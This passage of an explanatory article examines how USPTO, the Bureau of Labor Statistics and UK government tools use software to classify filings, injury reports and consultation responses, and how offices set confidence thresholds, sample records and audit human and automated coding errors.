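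USPTO's promise to act within two business days comes from a January 2023 notice, three years before Class ACT. The office's general page on design codes doesn't repeat the promise, so applicants should rely on the notice they receive for their own mark. A two-day turnaround would matter more now that codes become searchable before staff review. If USPTO sends the notice as soon as the software assigns the codes, the grocer could be the first person to check them and could have the supermarket code added before an employee opens the file. If it sends the notice only after staff review, searches will have been missing the logo in the meantime. The office hasn't announced when it sends the notice.

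The early results of the notices are the closest thing to a published error count for design codes. Between November 2005 and April 2006, USPTO coded about 25,723 applications and received about 877 suggestions from applicants through its design-code mailbox. It added codes in 464 cases, or about 1.8% of the applications, and decided the other 413 needed no change.

The true rate of omissions was surely higher, because many applicants must have ignored the notice or not known what to look for. But all 464 changes were additions, so these applicants did notice missing codes, which are the harder kind of error to spot. They probably managed this because they knew their own logos and had a short list with explanations. USPTO could publish the same count for applications coded by Class ACT. If applicants now found missing codes in, say, 5% of applications, that would be a warning sign, though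 people may also check more carefully when they know that software chose the codes.

The office's 2004 invitation to the public also brought in 1,792 suggestions about design codes and pseudo marks over about seven weeks in the fall of 2005, for both pending applications and registrations. The office made changes in 1,583 cases, or 88%, compared with 53% for the suggestions in the later count. USPTO didn't explain the difference. Perhaps the earlier batch came largely from professional searchers, who know the code manual well and had been complaining about errors for years. But even they can report a missing code only if they come across the logo without searching for that code.

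## Patent classification and the examiner's right to challenge it

A patent examiner who receives an application from an unfamiliar field can challenge its classification. If the challenge succeeds, the application may go to another examiner.

### How labels affect who examines an application

Suppose an inventor applies for a patent on an ice cream maker with a rotating container full of coolant. The application mentions that the machine could include a wireless thermometer, but the inventor claims only the container.

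Whoever classifies the application has to choose from more than 260,000 CPC symbols in a hierarchy up to 12 levels deep, according to *Use of Artificial intelligence (AI) in Auto-Classification*, a USPTO presentation to a WIPO committee. The symbol for this kind of container is A23G 9/086, an example from the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *USPTO Should Improve Governance to Promote Effective Oversight* (2025). Section A covers human necessities, A23 covers the treatment of foods, and the rest of the symbol narrows the subject to ice cream and then to this type of machine. Every application needs at least one C*. The inventor here claims the container but not the thermometer, so the container's symbol should carry a C* and the thermometer's shouldn't.

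According to the USPTO's manual, the routing software matches the C* symbols to the areas each examiner handles. It also uses the size of the examiner's docket (the files waiting for that person), the backlog in the field, and whether the application continues an earlier one. If the thermometer symbol gets a C* by mistake, the ice cream maker application may go to someone who examines thermometers.

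Classification also affects how many hours an examiner gets for a file. According to Managing IP's *USPTO patent boss lays out big changes to exam times and routing*, the office moved to basing these hours on the CPC, with extra time for features such as more than 20 claims. The change seems to have taken longer than planned. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *USPTO Needs to Improve Oversight and Implementation of Patent Classification* (2023) reported that the calculations still relied on the older United States Patent Classification (USPC). By 2025 the auditors described the C* symbols as the basis for both routing and time.

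### The test before launch

USPTO built its first classification software in-house. In August 2020 it was refining a prototype with help from classification experts (Such, *Artificial intelligence (AI) for patents*, 2020). Matthew Such, a group director at the office, returned to the patent advisory committee in November with test results for the C* labels. He called the automatic labels "very competitive" with the way the office had historically applied them (USPTO, *PPAC Transcript*, 2020). The questions that followed were all about AI search tools.

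The percentages in the table come from Such's slides, and the counts follow from them by arithmetic.

| | Automatic labels | Applied labels |
|---|---|---|
| Symbols reviewed | 1,141 | 1,228 |
| Deserved a C* and had one | 641 | 741 |
| Deserved a C* but lacked one | 206 | 196 |
| Had a C* but didn't deserve it | 196 | 222 |
| Rightly had no C* | 98 | 69 |
| Accuracy | 64.77% | 65.96% |
| Precision | 76.58% | 76.95% |
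| Recall | 75.68% | 79.08% |

Accuracy here is the share of symbols for which the decision was right, whether that meant adding a C* or leaving it off. Both scores are about 65%, which is worse than it looks. Roughly three-quarters of the reviewed symbols deserved a C*, so a clerk who put one on every symbol without reading anything would have scored 74% on the first set and 76% on the second. (Those labels would be useless for routing, since they wouldn't separate the claimed container from the thermometer.)

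A more informative test is whether symbols that should have a C* are more likely to get one than symbols that shouldn't. The software gave a C* to 76% of the symbols that should have had one and 67% of those that shouldn't. For the applied labels, the figures were 79% and 76%, a difference that could be due to chance. If anything, the software was slightly better at distinguishing what an inventor had claimed from what the application only mentioned, but neither set of labels did this well.

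The nearly equal figures were a reasonable argument for replacing the old labels with cheaper ones, but they didn't show that either set was good enough to route applications. The USPTO had already begun routing by C* in October 2020, a month before Such presented these figures.

Neither the slides nor the transcript explains how USPTO chose the applications. If it picked difficult ones, both sets of labels would be less accurate than labels on ordinary applications. The two sets also differ in size, so the reviewers apparently didn't judge both on the same list of symbols.

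It is also unclear who decided which symbols deserved a C*. Such mentioned feedback from experts, and USPTO later called the test an "intellectual validation", which suggests that people read the documents. If they could see the existing labels while they judged, they may have accepted some wrong ones, and the true scores would be lower. But experts can disagree about what a claim covers. If two experts agreed on only 75% of symbols, a score of 65% would be fairly close to the best anyone could do. USPTO could have measured this by having two people judge the same symbols and publishing how often they agreed.

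### The sample check after launch

At launch in December 2020, USPTO used automatic C* labels for only a portion of new applications. It planned to expand their use if the return on investment justified it, according to its *PPAC AI and IT Update* (2021).

The office set up two checks: it reviewed a sample immediately after classification, and the examiners who received the applications could challenge the results. *Patents artificial intelligence tools* (Such, 2021) reported that in May 2021 the office was also comparing automatic labels with a control group, using 250 applications a month. Agreement on the symbol and its C* together was 1.7% lower for the automatic labels than for the control. When the underlying symbol was correct, agreement on the C* was 0.6% higher.

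These differences are small and fit the earlier finding that the software did about as well as the old process. But they are again only comparisons, and the slide gives no absolute level of agreement. If reviewers agreed with 65% of the control labels, matching the control would still leave about a third of the labels wrong.

The second figure does separate two sources of error, though. The software decides which of an application's symbols get a C*, but it doesn't choose the symbols. If A23G 9/086 is missing from the ice cream maker's record, the software can't put a C* on it, however accurately it analyzes the claims.

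### Contractors' errors that USPTO accepted

Two contractors assign the initial classification symbols and have up to 29 days for each application. Their contracts allow a maximum error rate of 10%, measured in several categories. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found that the contractors' error rates for CPC classification averaged 19% and 27% from March 2021 through December 2022. In December 2022 both rates were near 30%, more than double the rate their improvement plans had projected.

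USPTO knew about these errors because its own classification specialists, called search and classification examiners, checked the contractors' work. It accepted the work anyway to avoid delaying examination, the contracting officer told the auditors. One contractor had been over the limit since 2017 and the other since 2020, but USPTO gave both interim ratings of "very good" for quality in 2021 and didn't put an improvement plan in place until 2022.

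A quality check can therefore find the errors without fixing them. Rejecting a bad classification makes the inventor wait longer, while accepting it leaves an examiner responsible for correcting it before the USPTO grants a patent.

USPTO is stricter about reclassification, in which contractors move existing documents to new symbols after a revision of the CPC. It rejects batches that exceed the error limit and inspects them again when the contractor resubmits them. The four contractors' average error rates ranged from 11.9% to 28.2%. On a third of the projects, USPTO rejected and reinspected batches at least five times, and on some as many as 15 times. Contractors finished 22% of the projects late. Rejection kept the worst batches out of the system, but it took up specialists' time and evidently didn't get contractors to do the work properly the first time.

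### How an examiner challenges a label

Suppose the ice cream maker application reaches the thermometer examiner with a C* on the wrong symbol. The examiner opens the Classification Allocation Tool, USPTO's system for these disputes, and fills in a form that lists every C* to add or remove. The examiner asks to remove the C* from the thermometer symbol and add one to A23G 9/086, and explains both requests. An examiner who sees that an application is misclassified but doesn't know the right symbol can consult a supervisor or a classification specialist.

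The examiner's supervisor then decides the challenge and can ask a search and classification examiner for guidance. The USPTO requires a manager's approval because a new label can move the file to another person's docket. If the supervisor denies the challenge, the file stays where it is and the examiner should receive a brief explanation.

If the supervisor agrees, the routing software may send the application to someone else based on the corrected labels. USPTO generally doesn't remove C* labels after the examiner submits a first action on the merits, which explains to the applicant which claims the examiner accepts or rejects and why. The thermometer examiner therefore needs to notice and report the error before then.

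### What happened to the challenges

The auditors analyzed 19,509 challenges from 886 examiners, covering fiscal years 2021 through 2023. One challenge can dispute several labels, and these contained 87,384 requests in total. The auditors chose groups of examiners with many challenges and many rerouted applications, so the figures don't describe the whole office.

About one request in ten (8,683) had no adequate explanation, and nearly all of those had no explanation at all. Most examiners (679 of 886) made at least one such request. Supervisors also denied 5,899 requests without giving a reason.

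Part of the problem was confusion about the rules. USPTO told the auditors that a request to remove a C* didn't need a comment, but its agreement with the examiners' union and its guidance to examiners both required one. Without a comment, a supervisor reviewing a request to remove the C* from the thermometer symbol has to read the claims to find out why. An examiner whose request comes back without a reason can't tell whether to give up or make a stronger argument.

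Most of the applications had only one challenge, but 1,895 had more. The auditors read the full history of the 17 applications with more than four challenges each. The end of the first challenge and the end of the last were 399 days apart on average, and 646 days apart in one case. Examiners had challenged the same symbols repeatedly. Some symbols were removed and later added back, and some applications returned to an examiner who had already had them.

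These 17 cases are the worst in a sample that was already skewed toward problem cases. They still show that an unlimited right to challenge can leave an application without an examiner willing to keep it. In 2022 the USPTO introduced a rule under which a supervisory search and classification examiner decides the fourth or any later challenge, and nobody can challenge that application again afterward.

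The audit does not give the number of successful challenges, which would have been the most useful figure for judging the labels. Poor data also kept the auditors from assessing how promptly supervisors reviewed the challenges.

### Which errors examiners have reason to report

The thermometer examiner has a good reason to challenge the ice cream file, because learning enough about ice cream makers to examine one takes time, and the examiner may never see another. Some examiners complained that filling in the form took too much time, but it may be quicker than examining the application.

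Now suppose the file goes to the right examiner, but the contractor has also given it a symbol for refrigerated trucks, without a C*. The extra symbol doesn't affect who gets the file. It will slightly inconvenience the next person who searches for refrigerated trucks, because an ice cream maker will appear in their results. The examiner could get the symbol removed, but would spend time on it and gain nothing.

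Like a missing design code, a missing symbol can do more harm because, if nobody adds it, later examiners may not find the application when they search for earlier inventions. USPTO may then grant a patent on something that isn't new. USPTO's manual requires a primary examiner to review the original classification personally, so examiners have a duty to look for such errors, but correcting them usually benefits someone else, years later.

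Some wrong labels help the examiner who receives them. A mistaken C* might bring in an easy application or, if labels determine examination time, extra hours to examine it. An examiner might also challenge a correct label to avoid an unwanted application. Supervisors are supposed to deny such challenges, but the repeated challenges suggest that their decisions didn't always settle the matter.

For all these reasons, the number of challenges is a poor measure of the number of errors, but USPTO seems to have used it as one. A USPTO official told the auditors that routing has evidently succeeded when an examiner doesn't try to have the application rerouted. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, an early business case for the classification software also proposed to measure success by whether "less than X%" of documents needed a C* challenge, but USPTO never replaced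 the X with a number.

Many examiners may not have known that they were checking labels chosen by software. In the auditors' August 2024 survey, only 56% of respondents knew that USPTO used AI to apply C* labels. About a fifth of examiners responded, so the figure may not hold for the rest. Examiners who don't know that software chose a label are less likely to learn what kinds of mistakes it makes. They could still spot an obvious error, such as an ice cream maker on a thermometer docket, whether software or a person made it.

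### The pause in CPC routing

Some examiners also complained directly to USPTO that the new routing system was giving them applications they weren't qualified to examine and that the challenge process was inefficient. In August 2022 USPTO paused the transition to CPC routing and went back to relying on the old USPC symbols.

This was probably the most effective correction, and it came from the people affected by the errors. But it took almost two years from the start of the new routing, and it was expensive. USPTO has to keep paying contractors to assign USPC symbols, even though it no longer updates the USPC for new technology. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General estimated the cost at between $3.8 million and $20.1 million from March 2021 to February 2027.

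It is hard to tell how much of the trouble came from wrong C* labels, because contractors' symbols were often wrong too and the routing software considered dockets and backlogs as well as expertise. USPTO may even have assigned some unfamiliar files on purpose. One of its stated goals was to retain as much expertise as possible, and officials told the auditors that giving examiners cases in new classification areas achieved this. Some supervisors and examiners thought it was causing a loss of expertise instead.

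At the time of the 2023 audit, USPTO had no date for resuming the transition. A page of USPTO's manual last modified in March 2026 describes CPC routing as the normal procedure, and the 2025 audit also describes it in the present tense. Neither mentions the pause, so it isn't clear whether USPTO has resumed CPC routing or kept the old description.

### The software for assigning symbols

The USPTO originally wanted its software to choose the CPC symbols as well as the C* labels. By May 2021 the software could produce a ranked list of symbols for each application, but Such reported that it still needed a way to decide where the list should stop. Patent documents typically have from a few to a dozen symbols. Keeping the top three for every application would omit correct symbols from complicated ones, while keeping the top twenty would add wrong symbols to simple ones.

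In its presentation at WIPO, USPTO said that some of the software's lists were close to the symbols a document already had, while others diverged from them. The software was not necessarily wrong when the lists diverged, because contractors with error rates of 19% and 27% had produced many of the classifications USPTO had on file. An expert would have to read each document to find out which list was better.

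USPTO stopped the rollout of the symbol feature because of problems with performance, technology and maintenance, and kept only the C* labels. In October 2022 it hired a contractor to build a replacement, which it hadn't released as of August 2024. By July 2024 USPTO had spent about $6.7 million on the two versions.

In its March 2025 reply to the auditors, USPTO still described its classification process as "non-AI (contractor)-based". It was exploring preference tests comparing automatic classification with contractors' work for use in searches. These tests could be more useful than the 2020 comparison because they would measure whether the symbols help people find earlier inventions. But examiners could prefer the software's symbols to those of contractors who regularly exceed the error limit, even if the software exceeds it too.

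People still seem to do much of the classification work in 2026. Govly's *USPTO Solicits Expert Patent Reclassification Services for CPC System* (2026) reports that in June USPTO looked for firms that could provide expert reclassification of up to 320,000 patent documents a year. The notice was only market research, according to GovContractFinder's *USPTO Patent Reclassification Services* (2026), and it concerned existing documents. Mondaq's summary of the April webinar says USPTO has used machine learning in classification for years but doesn't say whether the replacement is in use. The most likely arrangement is that contractors still choose most symbols and software adds the C* labels.

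The symbols are also gaining new uses. In October 2025 the USPTO began accepting applications to a pilot program that gives applicants the results of an automated search before examination. The search tool uses the patent application's CPC classification, according to Briefly's *USPTO Will Launch Pilot to Evaluate Results of New AI Search Tool*. A stray symbol for refrigerated trucks could therefore affect what the tool finds for the ice cream maker. Examiners might then have more reason to correct such symbols, if they see irrelevant results and trace them to the classification.

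### Classification tools at other offices

The European Patent Office (EPO) offers the public an AI tool that suggests CPC symbols for a piece of text. According to the EPO's announcement, *New*, users can change the required confidence level and the number of suggestions, and can copy the symbols into a patent search. A user who raises the confidence level should get fewer wrong suggestions but may lose some right ones. The USPTO's ranked lists had the same cutoff problem, but the EPO lets each user choose the cutoff for their own search. A bad suggestion might spoil that search, but it doesn't enter the record or send an application to the wrong examiner.

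The tool can show results at two levels of detail, which affects any comparison of accuracy between offices. If it suggests A23G 9/00 for the ice cream maker, it has the right main group but not the right subgroup, A23G 9/086. That suggestion would count as correct in a test of main groups but not in a test of subgroups. The International Patent Classification, which WIPO administers, is coarser than the CPC, so its symbols are easier for a tool to assign.

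The USPTO's 77% precision for automatic C* labels isn't comparable with a score for either kind of tool, because the C* software only had to decide yes or no for symbols already in the record, while a classifier has to find a handful of symbols among thousands. A fair comparison would need the same documents, the same level of the hierarchy and the same rule for counting a partly correct list. It would also need experts to classify the documents without seeing any tool's answer.

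## Choosing which records a person checks

An office that uses software to code its filings can have people check every record, only the records with the lowest confidence scores, or a random sample.

When staff in a busy office check every record, they can only glance at each one, and people who look through long runs of mostly correct codes miss many of the wrong ones. Checking only records with uncertain classifications puts staff time where errors are most common but leaves the rest unchecked. Checking a random sample catches few errors but lets the office estimate how common they are.

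### How a confidence threshold works

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) uses software to code reports of workplace injuries. *Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding* (Measure, 2017) describes how BLS decides which reports a person codes. For each report, the software calculates a probability for every possible code and picks the most probable one. BLS accepts that code if its probability exceeds a threshold; otherwise, a person codes the report.

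In an invented example, an office has 100,000 records, and its software scores above the threshold on 80,000 of them. The office accepts the software's codes for those records, and 3% are wrong, which makes 2,400 errors. People code the other 20,000 and get 8% wrong, which makes 1,600 errors. So 60% of the 4,000 errors are in records that no one saw, even though those records have the lower error rate.

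Better reviewers can't do much about this, because 2,400 errors would remain even if the staff made no mistakes on their 20,000 records. Raising the threshold would send more records to people, but that reduces errors only if people are more accurate than the software on those records. For example, a higher threshold might send people another 10,000 records, 8% of which the software had coded wrong. If people also get 8% wrong, the office pays for 10,000 more codings and has the same number of errors.

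A threshold on the score also ignores how serious an error would be. In customs, the tariff code determines how much duty an importer owes, so a wrong code on a container of machinery matters more than one on a parcel of socks. A customs office could require a higher score for expensive shipments. It would also need to check some accepted codes with low duty rates, because importers have good reason to report errors that raise their duty but no reason to report those that lower it.

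### Calibration

Software is well calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. About 90% of the codes with a score of about 90% should be correct. The office can then predict the number of errors before anyone checks the codes. If the 80,000 accepted codes have an average score of 97%, about 2,400 of them should be wrong. If the software is overconfident and only 92% are correct, 6,400 are wrong instead of the predicted 2,400.

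Poorly calibrated scores can still help an office choose which records to check. Suppose the software scores a group of easy records at 99% and is right on 90% of them, and scores a group of hard records at 80% and is right on 60%. Both scores are too high, but if people check every record scored below 95%, they will still check the hard ones. Software that scored every record at 85% and was right on 85% of them would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would not help anyone choose which records to check. An office needs scores that rank records by how likely they are to be right when it decides what to check, and it needs calibrated scores to estimate how many errors remain in the records nobody checked.

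An office using a generative language model could ask it to state its confidence in a code. But the model generates that number the same way it generates the rest of its answer, and the number may not match how often the model is right. The office would have to test the stated confidence against expert codes for its own records before using it to set a threshold, and repeat the test when it changed the model or the prompt.

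### Injury reports at the Bureau of Labor Statistics

BLS collects roughly 300,000 short descriptions of injuries a year, according to Measure's paper. In a typical one, a patient slips while a nurse is helping them into a wheelchair, and the nurse strains her lower back trying to catch them. BLS gives each case up to six codes: the worker's occupation (nurse), the nature of the injury (a strain), the part of the body (the lower back), the event (overexertion in catching), the source (the patient) and any secondary source.

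To test the software, BLS took a random sample of 1,000 cases from 2011 and hid their existing codes. In an independent review, three experts in different regions coded each case without consulting one another, and experts in the national office settled the disagreements. BLS treated the resulting codes as correct. Measure then compared them with the codes from the old manual process and from a new neural network.

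| Code | Correct, manual process | Correct, neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 68.3% | 78.6% |
| Nature of injury | 80.4% | 91.1% |
| Part of body | 84.4% | 91.9% |
| Event | 52.4% | 69.8% |
| Source | 62.8% | 75.8% |
| Secondary source | 79.4% | 85.0% |

The neural network made an estimated 39% fewer errors than the manual process, even though that process included automatic consistency checks and reviews by state and national staff.

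Some of the errors are disagreements about which code fits. Measure gives the example of a worker whose job title is "firefighter/paramedic", when the classification has separate codes for firefighters and paramedics. When BLS asked regional experts to code 1,000 cases, pairs of experts agreed 70.4% of the time on average. The 52.4% for events therefore doesn't mean that BLS staff misunderstood half the accidents.

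People in this test did worse than the software on ordinary cases, which makes it harder to assume that sending a difficult record to a person will fix it, though it may. *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*, a later set of slides by Measure, describes a way to find out. BLS tries every threshold from 0% to 100%. At each one, it uses the software's code if the score is above the threshold and the human code if it isn't, then compares the resulting mix with the expert answers. The best threshold gives the fewest errors. If people were worse than the software even on the hardest cases, the best threshold would be zero.

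This method works even if the scores are poorly calibrated, because it relies on the expert answers instead. The slides also describe the software's probabilities as close to the true ones. The method requires cases that the software, the ordinary staff and a panel of experts have all coded. An office like the USPTO would need to build that set for design codes before it could choose a threshold this way.

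### When the records change

Over several years, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) raised the share of codes that the software assigns. At first, it used the software only for review, according to *OSS in the Federal Statistical System* (Oh, 2024). The figures below come from BLS's *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year* (2025).

| Survey year | Occupation | Nature of injury | Event |
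|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 26% | 0% | 0% |
| 2016 | 75% | 70% | 14% |
| 2018 | 86% | 94% | 59% |
| 2019 | 90% | 94% | 73% |
| 2020 | 65% | 73% | 66% |
| 2022 | 83% | 95% | 93% |
| 2023 | 89% | 72% | 81% |

The drop in 2020 occurred because the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) chose to have people code every case that mentioned "covid" or "corona", since the illness was new and there were so many cases. BLS had trained the software on earlier injuries, so its scores were a poor guide to whether it could code COVID-19 cases. After BLS added COVID-19 cases to the training data, the software assigned about 92% of all codes for 2021 and 2022.

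The second drop, in 2023, probably happened because the software began using a new version of BLS's injury classification that year, though BLS doesn't explain the drop. The machine-coded share fell from 92–95% to 72–84% across all five kinds of injury code. The share for occupation, which uses a separate classification, rose. Measure had warned in 2017 that new classifications might force BLS to return to manual coding until it had enough new examples.

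Trademark offices face both problems. A new kind of product or a newly fashionable image can appear in filings before the software has been trained on many examples, and offices revise their classifications. A threshold that worked last year might then let through many more errors, and the scores might not show it. Measure's slides recommend moving slowly, keeping people involved, and holding back a sample of cases to reassess continually.

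The shares in the table measure how much work the software does, not how accurate it is. The 2017 test predates the current software, an open-source language model that BLS trained further on injury reports and has used since 2021. Oh lists biases inherited from the original model's internet text as a remaining challenge.

The neural network was also weak on rare injuries, though it did well on common ones. Measure calculated an F1 score for each code, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall and ranges from 0 to 1. The KWIK PANTRY record, with 75% precision and 60% recall, would score 0.67. The network's average score across all the codes for the nature of an injury, with each code counting equally, was only 0.54, although it was right in 91.1% of cases. The manual process did worse, averaging 0.38.

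BLS staff still review the coded results. Nextgov's *How the Bureau of Labor Statistics is Ditching Hand-coding Data* (2019) reported that they had more time for this and for contacting companies whose responses they needed. BLS has a second tool for coding the diaries in which households record their spending. According to Pollock, who presented it for the bureau, the tool made coding more than 70% faster without increasing the number of misclassified items, and people remained an important part of reviewing its output.

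### Sorting consultation responses with Consult

When the UK government asks the public about a proposal, officials may have to read tens of thousands of free-text answers. Consult, a generative AI tool from the government's Incubator for AI, sorts them. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *DSIT: Consult* describes a series of prompts that instruct a language model to identify whether each response agrees with the proposal, generate a list of topics, and match the responses to the topics.

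The first live test was a Scottish Government consultation on regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures. The government also had people review every response. *Scot Gov NSCP Evaluation Report* (French, Ryall and colleagues, 2026) gives an F1 score of 0.76 for matching responses to themes. The ranking of themes by frequency was nearly identical to the expert reviewers' ranking. The median review took 23 seconds, according to Digital Government Hub's *Consult Evaluation*.

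A score of 0.76 means that many individual matches were wrong or missing, but the ranking of themes still held because the errors were apparently spread across them. That is good enough for officials who want to know which concerns are most common. It wouldn't be good enough for trademark search, where a correct total of supermarket codes doesn't help the grocer if the grocer's own logo didn't get one. Injury statistics are more like the consultation, since BLS publishes totals and some opposite errors cancel out.

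Consult later sorted more than 50,000 responses for the Independent Water Commission, a review of the water industry. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that the sorting took about two hours and cost £240, and that experts needed 22 hours to check the results.

Twenty-two hours works out to about 1.6 seconds per response, which is too little time for anyone to read and check an answer. At the Scottish pace of 23 seconds, the experts could have checked about 3,400 responses, or 7% of the total. They must have looked at a selection or at summaries. A random 3,400 would give a good estimate of the error rate, but 3,400 found by browsing would not. The UK government had promised that officials would always review the themes and the sorting through a dashboard where they can filter and search the responses.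 Filtering by theme would show an official the responses that Consult wrongly put under that theme, but not the ones it wrongly left out. The commission's team did separately read the responses from stakeholders in detail.

The government also compared Consult with two groups of experts. Consult agreed with one or both groups almost 83% of the time, while the two groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time, according to MLex's *UK govt AI tool accelerated decision to abolish water regulator* (2025). Consult's test was easier, because when the experts disagreed, a match with either group counted as agreement. The higher figure therefore doesn't show that Consult was more reliable than the experts.

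If both percentages describe the same responses, the two groups of experts disagreed on 45% of them. Consult could have reached 83% by matching one group or the other on all of those, and matching the experts on only 69% of the responses where the groups agreed (38 of the remaining 55 percentage points). It could also have reached 83% by matching the experts on every response where the groups agreed, and matching one of the groups on 62% of the disputed ones. A fairer comparison would be how often Consult agreed with each group separately, and how often the groups agreed with each other.

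The UK's Department for Transport has a similar tool. Highways Magazine reports that the tool, without human help, found about 75% of the themes that people had identified. The figure was 90% in live pilots, where the department compared the tool's initial themes with a list that people had validated. The tool may have done better, or the consultations in the pilots may have been easier. But if the reviewers started from the tool's own list, they may have overlooked some of the themes it missed, which would inflate the figure.

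The tool also reached over 92% raw agreement with experts when matching responses to themes. Raw agreement overstates performance if it counts themes that both the tool and the expert left off. With 30 possible themes and two in a typical response, a tool that assigned no themes would agree with the experts 93% of the time. The tool probably did much better than that, because the magazine also rates its reliability as between "substantial" and "almost perfect". Those terms usually come from a scale that corrects for chance agreement.

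The department uses several language models together for this matching. An office could send a record to a person whenever the models disagree, instead of relying on any one model's stated confidence, but this would miss errors that all the models share.

### How many records to audit

A random sample gives every record a known chance of selection, so its error rate is a fair estimate for the rest. The office has to draw the sample from the records it accepted automatically, because it knows least about those. It can't learn about the 2,400 errors above the threshold by checking the records below it.

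Suppose an auditor checks 300 random records and finds no errors. If 1% of all the records were wrong, the chance of this would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 4.9%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. A shortcut for estimating this limit, which works only when the auditor finds no errors, is to divide three by the number of records checked.

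To estimate a rate, the auditor needs more records. The usual formula for 95% confidence is

sample size = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ margin²

where p is the expected error rate. For a rate of 5% and a margin of one percentage point, this gives 3.84 × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.0001, or about 1,825 records. Halving the margin takes four times as many, about 7,300. The total number of records hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so an office with a million filings needs about as many as one with 100,000. The USPTO's monthly sample of 250 applications for automatic C* labels was large enough to reveal a serious problem but too small to measure a change of a point or two in a single month.

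In the earlier example, an auditor who checked 1,825 of the 80,000 accepted records would find about 55 errors. The estimated error rate would be 3%, give or take 0.8 points, so the records nobody saw would contain roughly 1,800 to 3,000 errors. That estimate is precise enough to decide whether to change the threshold, but correcting the 55 errors would leave more than 2,300 in place.

This assumes that the auditor recognizes every error. If the auditor catches only 50% of errors, finding none in 300 records means only that the true error rate is below about 2%. The auditor should therefore code the sampled records without seeing the software's answers, as the BLS experts did. This is slow but practical for a few hundred records.

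A sample big enough overall can be too small for a rare code. If a design element appears in one logo out of 1,000, a sample of 1,825 will include about two. An office that cares about rare elements has to sample them separately, then weight the results when it calculates the overall rate.

The auditor also has to decide whether to count each missed code as an error or each logo with any missed code. If the grocer's logo needs five codes and the software assigns each correct code 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will assign all five only 77% of the time.

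### When someone chooses the cases

USPTO's checks on patent examiners' decisions show how an audit can go wrong. They test whether an examiner was right to allow or reject a patent, not how the office classified it, but a check on classification codes could have the same faults. Supervisors review examiners' work to evaluate and coach them, and a separate quality office audits a random sample.

*Intellectual Property* (2025), a report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that supervisors at the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) don't have to choose cases at random. One examiner told GAO that the supervisor let examiners pick which decisions to submit, so the examiner made sure to do those well. The resulting error rate measures the examiner's best work. Some parts of USPTO expect random selection, and the office offers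 tools for it.

When supervisors find an error, they can also coach the examiner instead of counting it in the examiner's rating. Officials told GAO that they usually do this the first time or two, because counting every error can discourage people. This may well be good management, but the ratings then understate the number of errors.

The rating formula makes things worse because it counts unreviewed decisions as error-free. Supervisors should review at least eight decisions a year for each examiner, who completes about 140 on average. USPTO divides the number of decisions with errors by all 140, including the 132 or so that no supervisor reviewed. An examiner with a clear error in all eight reviewed decisions would therefore get an error rate of 5.7% and pass, since the limit is 6.49%. To fail the examiner, the supervisor would have to find errors in ten decisions, and fewer than a fifth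 of examiners had that many reviewed. About 84% of examiners got one of the top two quality ratings in fiscal 2023.

An office could report a tiny error rate for any tool by reviewing only a few records and dividing the errors found by the total number of coded records. If it reviewed 100 of 100,000 coded records and found that all 100 were wrong, it would report an error rate of 0.1%.

### When auditors recheck only the errors

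The quality office avoids these problems by taking a random sample of about 12,000 decisions a year, or 1% of the total. Its reviewers mark each decision as compliant or noncompliant with patent law, but problems appear when someone checks the reviewers' work.

The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General examined those checks in *The United States Patent and Trademark Office Needs to Strengthen Its Patent Examination...* (2025). If a reviewer finds an error, the reviewer's supervisor, the examiner's supervisor and a quality specialist look at the finding, and more people get involved if the examiner's department disputes it. But about 82% of findings were compliant, and USPTO had no written policy requiring anyone to recheck those. It couldn't show the auditors that anyone had rechecked them from fiscal 2021 through 2023.

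GAO found the same imbalance in the completed reviews that managers reopened. Between fiscal 2021 and May 2024, managers changed the outcome of 41 reviews, 39 of them from noncompliant to compliant. The formal record didn't include a reason for 30 of the 41 changes. USPTO generally doesn't let managers record a new error once the examiner's department has seen the review. The department could report a missed error itself, but that would lower its own quality score.

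Checking only one kind of finding can make an estimate worse even if every correction is right. Suppose reviewers look at 1,000 decisions and mark 180 as noncompliant. Of these, 18 are actually fine, while 41 of the 820 compliant ones contain errors that the reviewers missed. The true number of bad decisions is 180 − 18 + 41, or 203. If managers recheck only the 180 and correctly remove the 18 false alarms, the reported error rate falls from 18% to 16.2%. The true rate is 20.3%, so the estimate was closer before the recheck. (These numbers are invented too.)

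The 41 changes were too few to matter much, since the quality office did over 40,000 random reviews in that period. The bigger uncertainty is how many of the compliant findings were wrong, which nobody has measured.

In its reply to the inspector general, USPTO pointed out that a compliant finding means the reviewer and an experienced examiner agree, while a noncompliant finding means they disagree. That is a sensible reason to spend more time on noncompliant findings, but compliant ones still deserve some, because the reviewer has read the examiner's decision and may have overlooked the same problem. Similarly, an office that rechecks only the codes its staff changed would miss any errors in the codes they left alone.

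USPTO's second safeguard was to audit reviewers whose rate of noncompliant findings was more than three standard deviations above or below the average. But the average was low and the rates varied a lot, so the lower limit was negative. The check could flag an unusually strict reviewer, but not one who never found an error. For example, if the average is 11% and the standard deviation is 4 points, the limits are 23% and −1%.

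The method therefore couldn't select a lenient reviewer. One reviewer found only 3 of 231 decisions noncompliant with the rule against patenting obvious inventions, when the average rate of about 11% would suggest 25. That difference is far too large to be chance if the cases were similar, though this reviewer may have received unusually good decisions. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found that eight of the 62 reviewers had significantly low rates in at least two of three years, and the quality office hadn't audited any of them this way. USPTO replied that it had already recognized the skew and was testing a method that would include compliant findings.

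### Targeted reviews and reported rates

USPTO also deliberately chose a difficult group to check, running about 2,500 reviews of applications that it was about to approve and that belonged to large families of related patents. The main worry was double patenting, in which the same owner gets a second patent on the same invention or an obvious variation of it. The quality office found errors of some kind in almost 39% of these reviews in fiscal 2022 and 2023.

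The director of the quality office told the auditors that USPTO couldn't apply the 39% figure to patents in general because it hadn't selected the cases statistically. That is correct, and 39% would be a very misleading estimate of the overall error rate. But a targeted review is a good way to find errors and learn where they are common. The inspector general wanted USPTO to publish the results anyway, and USPTO agreed to share them.

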